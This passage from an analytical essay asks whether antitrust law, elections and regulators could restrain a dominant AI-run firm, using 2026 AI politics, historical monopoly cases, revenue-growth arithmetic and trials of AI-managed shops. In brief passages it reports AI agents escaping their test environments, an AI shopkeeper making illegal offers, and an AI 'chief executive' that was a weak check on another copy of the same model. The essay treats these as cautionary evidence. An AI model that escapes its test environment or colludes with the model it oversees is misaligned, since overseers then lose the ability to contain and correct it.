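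Cato's figures are compatible with the exit polls, because a voter can call several issues major factors and still care most about the cost of living. Voters who called AI and data centres an important factor were more likely to vote for Democrats, but the exit polls cannot show whether the issue influenced their choice. Some may have already preferred the Democrat and adopted one of the candidate's favourite arguments.

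The local measures are better evidence, because people voted only on data centres. But they voted as neighbours worried about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and somebody can vote to keep a data centre out of town and still use a chatbot every day. Standard Oil's opponents were mostly not judging it as customers either. An AI-run firm with popular products could still make enemies wherever it needed land and electricity, though they might be satisfied if it built somewhere else. Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia around the time of the election.

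### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI policy, both with donors who had made their money in technology. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stricter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

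NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at at least $54 million and Public First's at over $63 million. Leading the Future did better, at least on paper. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

This comparison is little evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without its support. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal campaign finance records and found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had been much bolder in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates, spending $50.7 million there.

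Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June despite his side's spending advantage. His defeat may have been the industry's most important win, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. If Leading the Future's money made a difference, it kept one critic out of Congress without putting an opponent of regulation in his place.

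Both networks also backed other primary winners. Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly survived a challenge from the left, and Leading the Future spent over $300,000 supporting Jared Moskowitz in Florida. Both candidates won in November.

Defeating someone like Bores is partly meant to frighten other politicians, an effect that a count of wins and losses does not measure. The cryptocurrency industry used a large fund this way in 2024, to punish its critics and reward its friends. With AI the approach seems to have backfired. The attack on Bores mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. An AI-run firm with hardly any employees would not face such a protest.

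The industry's largest bet on a competitive general election also failed. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to defend Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas. Democrats won nearly all of the statewide races there. It was a terrible year for Republicans generally, so these defeats do not prove that the money had no effect, but they do show that even very large sums could not overcome what voters thought.

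Money may be more useful after an election, because a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, while its opponents need to stop it only once. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats are on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 in the House, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). With 54 senators, they would need six Republicans to reach 60. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 13 Republican senators and up to about 40 Republican representatives.

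However, a donation does not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state regulations that the group's donors opposed. Alex Jacquez, who advised President Biden, thinks members of Congress will fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. That is plausible while the issue stays prominent. The electricity companies lost in 1935 despite winning two votes in the House, but they faced a president who wanted the law.

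### Demands, promises and acts

The proposals that would most reduce AI companies' power have made the least progress. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for breaking up OpenAI and proposed a bill to give the public a 50% stake in AI companies. After the election, he also cited the ballot results to argue for a national ban on new data centres.

The government could take a public stake even in a lawfully dominant firm, which would give it votes, information and a share of the profits. But a government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever it slowed the industry. Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that fund themselves from AI profits and no longer need their citizens' taxes. A large public stake could create some of that dependence on AI profits, even if the bill's supporters intended the opposite.

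Official action so far has been much milder. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The agency can compel companies to produce documents, and an investigation can lead to a lawsuit, but the investigation alone does not change what a company may do.

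On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee them. "Self-police", the term used in the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), is a fair summary because nobody can enforce the accord in court.

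| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Voters approved 40 measures | Binding in many places, mostly on new construction |
| FTC investigation | Under way | No new limits, though the agency can demand documents |
| White House accord | Signed in September | None that a court can enforce |
| Independent testing of AI systems, and liability for harm | Democrats plan bills for 2027 | None unless Congress acts |
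| 50% public stake | Sanders has proposed a bill | None unless Congress acts |
| Breakup of OpenAI | Sanders has called for it | None without a court order or a new law |

The incoming Congress has mostly announced hearings and investigations. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Senator Maggie Hassan, who expects to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* (2026). In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases where their AI systems did things their designers had not intended. These Democrats' committees will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

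Democrats also plan several bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts representative, wants independent experts to test leading AI models against safety standards and wants to make clear that companies can be liable when their systems cause harm. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, has promised to protect consumers from higher electricity costs. These bills would regulate what AI companies do, but none would break up a company or limit its size. Such regulation might be more useful against dangerous products, but it would leave a careful, law-abiding firm free to keep growing.

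All of them face Trump's veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, still thinks legislation is more likely than people expect, because a crisis could win over more Republicans, and Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. States may act first, since their legislators have introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two sessions.

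The investigation with the widest support concerns the chipmaker Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have said about it. In November, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive with what its board called "input from senior levels of the United States government". Members of both parties then demanded to know who had intervened. They also want to know whether the company complied with American export controls.

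This response is more promising than the partisan fight over regulation, but it depends on suspicions of lawbreaking and favouritism. An AI-run firm that obeyed the export rules and kept away from politicians would give the two parties less to agree on.

### When antitrust law gets in the way of a slowdown

Antitrust law may also prevent powerful firms from restraining themselves. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to coordinate to slow development while safety research caught up. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety discussions. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day.

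Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the executives agreed to compete less, so that customers would get worse products for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They also accept that any company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

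The legal problem comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between competitors. To win, the subscribers must first prove an agreement. A public essay and some approving replies might show only that several executives held the same opinion. If there was an agreement, the companies would have to defend it, and good intentions might not be enough.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful, and that anyone who believes this about an industry should ask Congress for an exemption. The justification for an agreement to release AI systems more slowly is uncomfortably similar,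 though such an agreement is not quite the same as a ban on bidding.

Sharing safety information is much less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that this policy could be a model for AI companies, but warns that it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Two companies could probably tell each other about a way to make a model misbehave, but it is much less clear that they could agree to postpone their next models by six months.

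The companies disagree about whether they need special protection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they did not have to wait for an exemption to start working on safety, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

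Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made the "moat-digging" charge. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulations can make it expensive for new companies to enter a market, and an exemption would then let the protected, established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Both objections are reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a later chief executive could use the same exemption to delay a competitor's product or keep prices up.

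Other officials think existing law is flexible enough. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading AI company with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the antitrust laws do not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. His statement is reassuring about technical work, but it does not settle whether an agreement to slow down counts as legitimate collaboration, which the subscribers deny. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put this question to several contributors in November, so the question was still open two months after the lawsuit.

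Everyone accepts the option of each company slowing down alone, and OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its AI agents escaped their test environments. But senior employees of several AI companies had said in July that they faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Critch's story of the production web depends on the same pressure. If he is right, strict enforcement of section 1 could keep companies competing when a joint pause would be safer.

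Congress could avoid most of the problem by imposing the same limits on every company. A company that delays a product because a statute requires it has not conspired with anybody, and its competitors would have to wait too. This would require the legislation that voters want and Trump opposes.

### Did voters want weaker enforcement?

One election cannot show whether public anger usually overcomes lobbying. Antitrust enforcement has a longer record, and it became much weaker in the United States from the 1970s. If voters asked for this, democracy was working as it should, but if business brought it about against their wishes, the no-response view is more convincing.

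In *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement in the United States* (2022), Filippo Lancieri, Eric Posner and Luigi Zingales used several datasets on enforcement to compare its decline with public opinion and with what elected politicians and their nominees had said. They found no popular demand for weaker enforcement. Unelected officials and judges brought about most of the decline. Few of the nominees had expressed scepticism about antitrust law at their confirmation hearings, so voters and senators had little warning of what they would do.

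The usual explanation for the decline of antitrust enforcement is that Chicago school economists persuaded judges that much of it was harming consumers. Lancieri and his co-authors doubt that academic ideas had much influence except where they suited big business, which they think exerted its own influence behind the scenes. This part of their argument is harder to establish because Chicago's criticisms of antitrust law nearly always suited big business, so few examples could separate the effect of the ideas from the effect of the money behind them. Hidden influence also leaves few records, and they infer it partly by ruling out other explanations.

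The finding that voters did not ask for weaker enforcement is stronger, but voters also did not punish anyone for it. Most people probably never noticed, since a change in the legal test for predatory pricing gets little public attention. Business influence might work best on this kind of issue, which companies follow closely and most voters do not.

Voters were paying attention to AI in 2026, which may be why the industry's spending had so little effect on the elections. But a law on AI testing would contain technical details, such as which models need a test, who may conduct it and what counts as failing. Lobbyists could weaken a popular law by changing these details once most voters had stopped paying attention.

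### Do bigger firms lobby more?

If Zingales is right that market power and political power reinforce each other, firms should lobby more as their share of a market grows. The economists Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti examined this in *Political Power and Market Power* (2021), using American data on mergers, lobbying spending and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017.

One reason to expect mergers to increase lobbying is that a favourable regulation often benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to obtain it. Suppose a regulation is worth *V* to an industry of *n* equal firms, and a lobbying campaign that is sure to succeed costs *c*. Each firm gains *V*/*n*, so it will pay for the campaign alone only if *V*/*n* exceeds *c*. If *k* of the firms merge, the new firm gains *kV*/*n*.

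Suppose a regulation would be worth $90 million, split equally among nine firms, and the campaign for it would cost $15 million. Each firm would gain only $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign. If three of them merged, the new firm would gain $30 million and could profitably pay for the whole campaign. This is much simpler than the paper's model, which also covers how the firms compete in their market.

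But a merger could also reduce lobbying. Two companies that had lobbied against each other would stop, and the merged company would need only one office in Washington. To find out which effect was larger, Cowgill and his colleagues compared political spending before and after mergers. They added together what the companies had spent before merging, so that spending wouldn't seem to rise just because two companies had become one.

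They found that mergers were associated with more spending on lobbying, both by the merged firms and by industry trade associations. After merging, firms were also more likely to set up their own lobbying teams and political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money. The evidence that campaign contributions increased was weaker.

The paper documents an association between mergers and lobbying, but mergers may not have caused all of it. A company that expected a big fight over regulation might both merge and lobby to prepare for it, or it might lobby to get the merger approved. Still, the results fit Zingales's account well, and they suggest that mergers do political harm that antitrust officials do not normally consider when they look at prices.

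The reasoning would apply to an AI-run firm even if it never merged with anyone. A firm that grew from a tenth of a market to nine-tenths would receive nearly all the benefit of any regulation that helped the industry, and would not need to persuade competitors to share the cost. The study doesn't show whether breaking up such a firm would reverse the effect, because it covered only mergers. After a breakup, the successor firms could pay for a shared trade association.

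### Live Nation and the states

A company trying to escape an antitrust case in the United States also has to deal with more than one enforcer. Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, merged with the ticket seller Ticketmaster in 2010, after the Justice Department accepted promises about how the combined company would behave. In May 2024 the department and a large group of states sued to break up the company, accusing it of using its control over concerts, venues and tickets to shut out competitors.

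The trial began in March 2026, and within days the Justice Department settled on terms that let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. The case would have ended there if the department had been the only plaintiff, but most of the states refused to join the settlement and continued without the department. In April the jury found that the company had operated an illegal monopoly.

Prosecutors often settle because they might lose, so the settlement does not prove that Live Nation had bought influence. But the verdict suggests that the prosecutors who settled gave up a case they could have won. It also shows why a company cannot easily protect itself by winning over one administration. State attorneys general belong to both parties, many are elected, and they can sue under federal antitrust law whether or not the federal government approves. The case may then be decided by jurors, who do not depend on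 campaign donations.

The jury's verdict does not break up the company, because only a judge can order Live Nation to sell Ticketmaster. A judge who followed the Google rulings would want to know how much of Live Nation's dominance came from the illegal conduct. The states have one advantage over the enforcers in the Google search case. Live Nation acquired Ticketmaster in a merger, so there is a fairly obvious place to divide the company.

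States could be just as important in restraining AI companies, through antitrust suits or their own safety laws. Leading the Future's main goal is a national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, which would remove part of that protection. If Congress adopted it, a company that opposed an AI safety rule would have to persuade only the federal government, rather than each state.

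## Whether the response would come soon enough

The states sued Live Nation fourteen years after it merged with Ticketmaster, and no judge has yet decided whether to separate the two. Such a delay does not make a concert promoter much harder to break up, but an AI-run firm might be many times larger, and much harder to do without, by the time a court ruled on it.

### How long governments have taken

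The response lag is the time from when a firm becomes dominant to when a measure against it takes effect. In the table, the first official action is the step that began the proceedings in question, so earlier efforts that failed or changed little, such as Ohio's suit against Standard Oil, are left out. The dates of dominance are the least certain. Where the evidence shows only that a firm was dominant by a certain year, the actual lag may be longer than the one listed. Google's date comes from Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling, in which he found that 80% of American searches already went through Google in 2009.

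| Case | Dominance | First official action | Decision | Effect | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | By 1773 | 1773 | 1858 | 1858 | 85 years or more |
| Standard Oil | About 1879 | November 1906 | May 1911 | December 1911 | About 32 years |
| US utility groups | Late 1920s | 1928 | August 1935 | 1952 | About 24 years |
| Bell System | By 1934 | November 1974 | January 1982 | January 1984 | 50 years or more |
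| IBM | By 1969 | January 1969 | January 1982 (case dropped) | None | – |
| BAA | 1987 | March 2007 | 2009 | 2009–2013 | 22 to 26 years |
| Microsoft | By 1998 | May 1998 | June 2001 | 2001–2002 | 3 years or more |
| Israeli groups | By 2010 | October 2010 | December 2013 | December 2019 | 9 years or more |
| Google search | By 2009 | October 2020 | August 2024; remedies September 2025 | February 2026, in part | 16 years or more |
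| Ant Group | By 2020 | 2 November 2020 | 3 November 2020 | 3 November 2020 | Unclear |
| Meta | Not proved | December 2020 | November 2025 (case lost) | None | – |

In several of the longest cases, most of the time passed before governments took action. Standard Oil had been dominant for about 27 years when the federal government sued, the Bell System for at least 40, BAA for 20 and Google for at least 11. Officials knew about these firms all along, and had approved the Bell monopoly and created BAA's. A society frightened of a firm might act sooner.

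The same figures suggest that faster courts would help less than people might hope. Vasant (2026) reports in *FTC's Ferguson says US courts ought to make rules* that the FTC's Andrew Ferguson wants procedural rules to stop antitrust suits from dragging on for years. But even if Mehta had ruled on everything within a year of the filing, the response would still have come more than a decade after Google became dominant.

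### How much a firm can grow during a lawsuit

If a firm doubles in size every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

The Google search suit took about 58.5 months from filing to the ruling on remedies. In that time, a firm that started with $1 billion in annual revenue would grow to about $29 billion if its revenue doubled every year, or about $860 billion if it doubled every six months. The larger figure is nearly twice Alphabet's current annual revenue of about $470 billion (Truthdig, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*).

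Large companies almost never grow this fast, but some AI companies recently have. Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue rose 14-fold in a year, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). That is a doubling roughly every three months. Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), which implies a doubling about every five and a half months. By 31 October its run rate was about $81 billion, according to a later filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

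A run rate, or annualised revenue, is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) explains that critics consider the measure imprecise or even misleading, and OpenAI's figures show why. In September, press reports put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but the Financial Times then saw investor documents that put it close to $50 billion. Much of the gap came from sales through partner companies. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* adds that Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI does not, so someone had apparently tried to calculate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

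| Figure | Amount | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | From the company's filing; interim accounts are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | The same |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Unaudited; the company gave it to investors |
| Anthropic, run rate at 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Unaudited; the company's own measure |
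| OpenAI, annualised, end of September 2026 | About $50 billion | Unaudited; from documents that the press saw |
| OpenAI, earlier reports | About $70 billion | From unnamed sources, and includes partners' sales |

OpenAI has grown more slowly than Anthropic. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, which puts its revenue at around $13 billion. Comparing this with the $50 billion figure suggests that its revenue has doubled roughly every eight months. The estimate is crude because it compares a full year's revenue with a projection from one month.

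None of these rates could last as long as the Google suit. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If Anthropic's revenue kept doubling about every three months, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it would pass that total in under three years, about two years before a suit of that length ended. By the end of the suit, it would be more than 250 times today's world output. Faster economic growth would not make this possible. In the most extreme scenario Anthropic has published, the American economy grows by 15% a year, according to Truthdig. At that rate, the world economy would only about double during the suit.

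Even doubling every six months would take Anthropic's revenue to about $70 trillion. Truthdig reports that the company's filing implied a total possible market of $40 trillion a year, based on the value of all the world's knowledge work, and even this very optimistic figure would be too small. Revenue is not quite the same as output, since it includes what a company pays its suppliers, but the difference does not change the conclusion.

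Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth rate "may not be sustainable", and PYMNTS mentions a revenue target of $190–200 billion for 2028. To reach that target from October's run rate, its revenue would have to double about every 16 months. A firm growing at that slower pace would still grow about 13-fold during a suit as long as the one against Google. If its revenue doubled every year instead, it would reach about $2.4 trillion by the end of the suit, or 2% of current world output. 80,000 Hours found that no company today has revenue equal to even 1% of world output.

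These companies are only a rough guide to an AI-run firm, because people run them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with human trustees can elect most of the board. An AI-run firm might grow faster because it would not have to wait for people to read reports and approve plans, or more slowly because customers and lenders could be reluctant to deal with it. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It is not obvious that they would give as much to a company that no person controlled.

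### The evidence that governments would be too late

Enforcers admit that they have been slow. David Lawrence, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in March 2026 that there was a "pretty wide consensus that we probably waited too long" when the big internet platforms were growing (MLex, 2026). He had worked in the division for ten years, so he was partly criticising his own colleagues.

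A dominant firm may also have moved into another market by the time a case ends. An expert interviewed in Naked Capitalism's *Top Antitrust Expert* says the European Commission spent five years investigating Google's shopping service while Google extended its search monopoly from desktop computers to phones. The expert thinks it was already far too late when the Commission opened an investigation of phones in 2015. An AI-run firm that could enter new industries quickly would be even harder to pursue one market at a time.

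SIEPR's *The next battleground in antitrust?* (2025) reports a related complaint from the economist Susan Athey, who was chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division for two years. She said that phone makers would not allow some of the products that new AI companies wanted to offer, and that the rules needed to let those companies compete fairly were coming too slowly. But she also thought a new company was as likely to enter the market for mobile devices as at any time in the previous 15 years, because AI companies would need another way to reach customers. Her remarks therefore support both the view that markets would respond first and the view that regulation would come too late.

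Athey's research with Fiona Scott Morton suggests how delay could become harder to reverse. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study prices and wages and do not discuss the length of litigation. In their main model, a foreign monopolist sells AI to a country's firms, which use it only if it is no more expensive than producing the old way. In the simplest version, where the monopolist charges only a fee for each unit produced, the highest fee it can charge is

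*p* = *m* − *s*,

where *m* is the cost of making a unit without AI, and *s* is the cost of the skilled labour that a firm still needs when it uses AI.

Suppose that *m* is $100 and *s* is $40. The AI company can then charge up to $60. If it charges the full $60, a government could shut it down at no lasting cost to its customers, who could go back to producing for $100. But Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country may lose the ability to produce the old way as workers' skills fade and suppliers close, which would leave it less able to bargain with or regulate the AI company. If the cost of the old way rose to $200 while the fee stayed at $60, customers would pay $100 more per unit after a shutdown. A cheap and generous supplier would therefore be the hardest to remove, much as in Critch's story of the production web.

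They mention two further risks. Concentrated ownership may give AI companies more political power and make them harder to tax, even if the owners live in the country. A hostile trading partner could also gain control of a dominant supplier and might use it to weaken the country instead of to make money. They had governments in mind, but a misaligned AI in charge of the supplier could have similar aims.

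Revenue may also rise more slowly than an AI system's abilities. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that using AI in its own research could make its models advance faster than its safety measures, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI systems take over the work of improving AI. If a system improved quickly in this way, officials who judged the danger by last quarter's sales would be relying on outdated information.

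### The case that governments could act in time

Governments do not have to wait for the end of a lawsuit. China stopped Ant's share sale the day after regulators summoned Jack Ma. Democracies can be almost as quick. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the British Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers order British Steel to keep its blast furnaces running. Ministers could do this against the wishes of the company's Chinese owner, without anyone having to prove that the owner had broken the law.

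These examples show that governments can issue an order quickly, but restructuring a firm can take longer. Ma did not give up control of Ant until 2023. British Steel was also losing money, and its furnaces were in one place. Still, an order that froze an AI-run firm's expansion for a few months might be enough if it gave officials time to do something more lasting.

The Sherman Act also allows a court to restrain a firm temporarily while the government's suit is still going on. In October 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of violating an earlier settlement, and by December Judge Jackson had ordered the company to stop requiring computer makers to take its browser along with Windows. An appeals court threw out the order the following June. The European Commission can impose similar "interim measures" when competition faces serious and irreparable damage. It used this power against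 the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, for the first time in 18 years.

Injunctions are much less useful against a firm that has obeyed the law. To get one before trial, the government usually has to show that it will probably win, and the Commission needs at least preliminary evidence of a violation. An AI-run firm that had simply made better products could defeat the request, and would win the trial, because it had not broken the law.

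FTC commissioner Mark Meador rejects the claim that existing antitrust tools cannot keep up with technology, and says people have made that claim before. He has a point, because the Sherman Act's broad wording has covered oil, telephones and software without Congress rewriting it for each, but that wording does not shorten trials.

Governments have more time to respond than you would expect from the revenue figures, because an AI company has to obtain chips, buildings and electricity, usually years ahead. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur only about half of that by the end of 2030. Officials can see data centres being built, and they can withhold permits or pressure suppliers.

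This is probably the best reply to the too-late view, but it has two weaknesses. First, AI companies keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, then by the end of a suit like Google's a firm could train an equally capable system for about 1/160 of the original cost. Second, suppliers might resist pressure to cut off a good customer. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon and Google, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success.

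A company with $81 billion in annual sales also cannot spend $81 billion as it likes. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, so about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue went to computing. Its operating profit in the second quarter was $974 million, on revenue of $11.56 billion. The widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is a poor guide to how much the company can spend, because about $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

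But a firm can have more power than its revenue or profit implies. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, most of which evidently came from investors rather than customers. An AI that ran such a company could direct all of it. Computing also differs from most expenses, because an AI system that wanted to become more powerful would value the chips themselves. According to CNA, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. That may be a tiny expense for the buyers, but some may find it hard to work without the software.

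### What would settle the question

The growth formula can be turned around to give the time that officials would have. Suppose there is a size at which nobody could stop the firm any longer, and that it is *N* times the firm's size when officials begin to act. The firm will reach it after

*T* = *d* × log₂ *N*,

and the response comes in time only if it takes less than *T*.

| Firm's size when officials begin to act, relative to that limit | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every three months |
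|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| One-hundredth | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| One-thousandth | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Nobody knows where the limit is, and it probably depends more on how much people rely on the firm than on its sales. The table also assumes steady growth, which can't last forever, but it does show which facts matter. How fast an AI-run firm could grow depends on whether it could keep getting more out of its existing chips or would have to wait for new ones. We can't tell which from 2026 revenue figures.

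The timing of a response also depends on how early anybody would notice. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's full finances first became public in October 2026, when it was already enormous. The earlier figure for OpenAI was about 40% too high by OpenAI's own method of counting, but if a firm doubles every six months, an error of that size corresponds to only about three months of growth. It would be far more serious to fail for several years to notice that an AI was making the firm's decisions, which sales figures cannot reveal.

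The third is whether officials would already have the legal power to act. President Truman acted quickly in April 1952, when he ordered the seizure of most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. But eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress, and the companies got their mills back.

Passing a law in advance also has drawbacks. Barnett (2026) describes regulators considering action in AI before they can identify significant harm to competition. Goldstein and Salib's concern about weakening the reward for innovation applies here too. Dennis Carlton, an economist who spoke on the same panel as Athey, worries that a country with strict rules could lose its advantage to one that ignored them.

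These are good reasons not to break up AI companies now, but weaker reasons not to give officials a power they could use later. A legislature could, for example, allow regulators to freeze a firm's purchases of computing for 90 days if they had evidence that an AI was running the firm, and require a judge's approval for any extension. Such a law would do little harm while no firm met the condition, although officials could abuse it, as China's treatment of Ant suggests. Without it, officials who noticed a firm when it was at one-hundredth of the limit and doubling every six months would have about three years and four months to act before it reached the limit. None of the American lawsuits in the table produced a lasting remedy that quickly.

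## Whether the remedies would work on a firm run by an AI

Even a timely order may not work on an AI-run firm. Legislators and judges designed fines, breakups and changes of management for companies run by people. Nobody has yet used them on an AI-run firm, and existing AI-run businesses are tiny.

### Shops and cafés with AI managers

The best-documented trials come from Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI systems in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. In 2025 they had a version of Anthropic's Claude model, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went better. Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times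 before making an offer. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

People still approved the purchases, delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also caught legal mistakes. Claudius was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, which a 1958 federal law forbids, and it offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage.

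The second phase also tested whether one AI could supervise another. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. A company that used one copy of a model to oversee another might get a similarly weak check.

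Andon Labs then opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. An agent called Luna orders the stock, sets the prices, hires the staff and plans their shifts. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna started with $100,000 and a $7,500-a-month lease. After five months it had just over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Pricing was one problem, as Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

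The true loss may be larger, because Andon Labs was probably paying some of the bills. Luna had apparently spent about $60,000, and five months' rent would account for $37,500 of that. The remaining $22,500 or so is very little for stock and two employees' wages.

Luna is also a lenient manager. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot the attendance policy it had written, and dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy. People at the lab reviewed the dismissal and carried it out.

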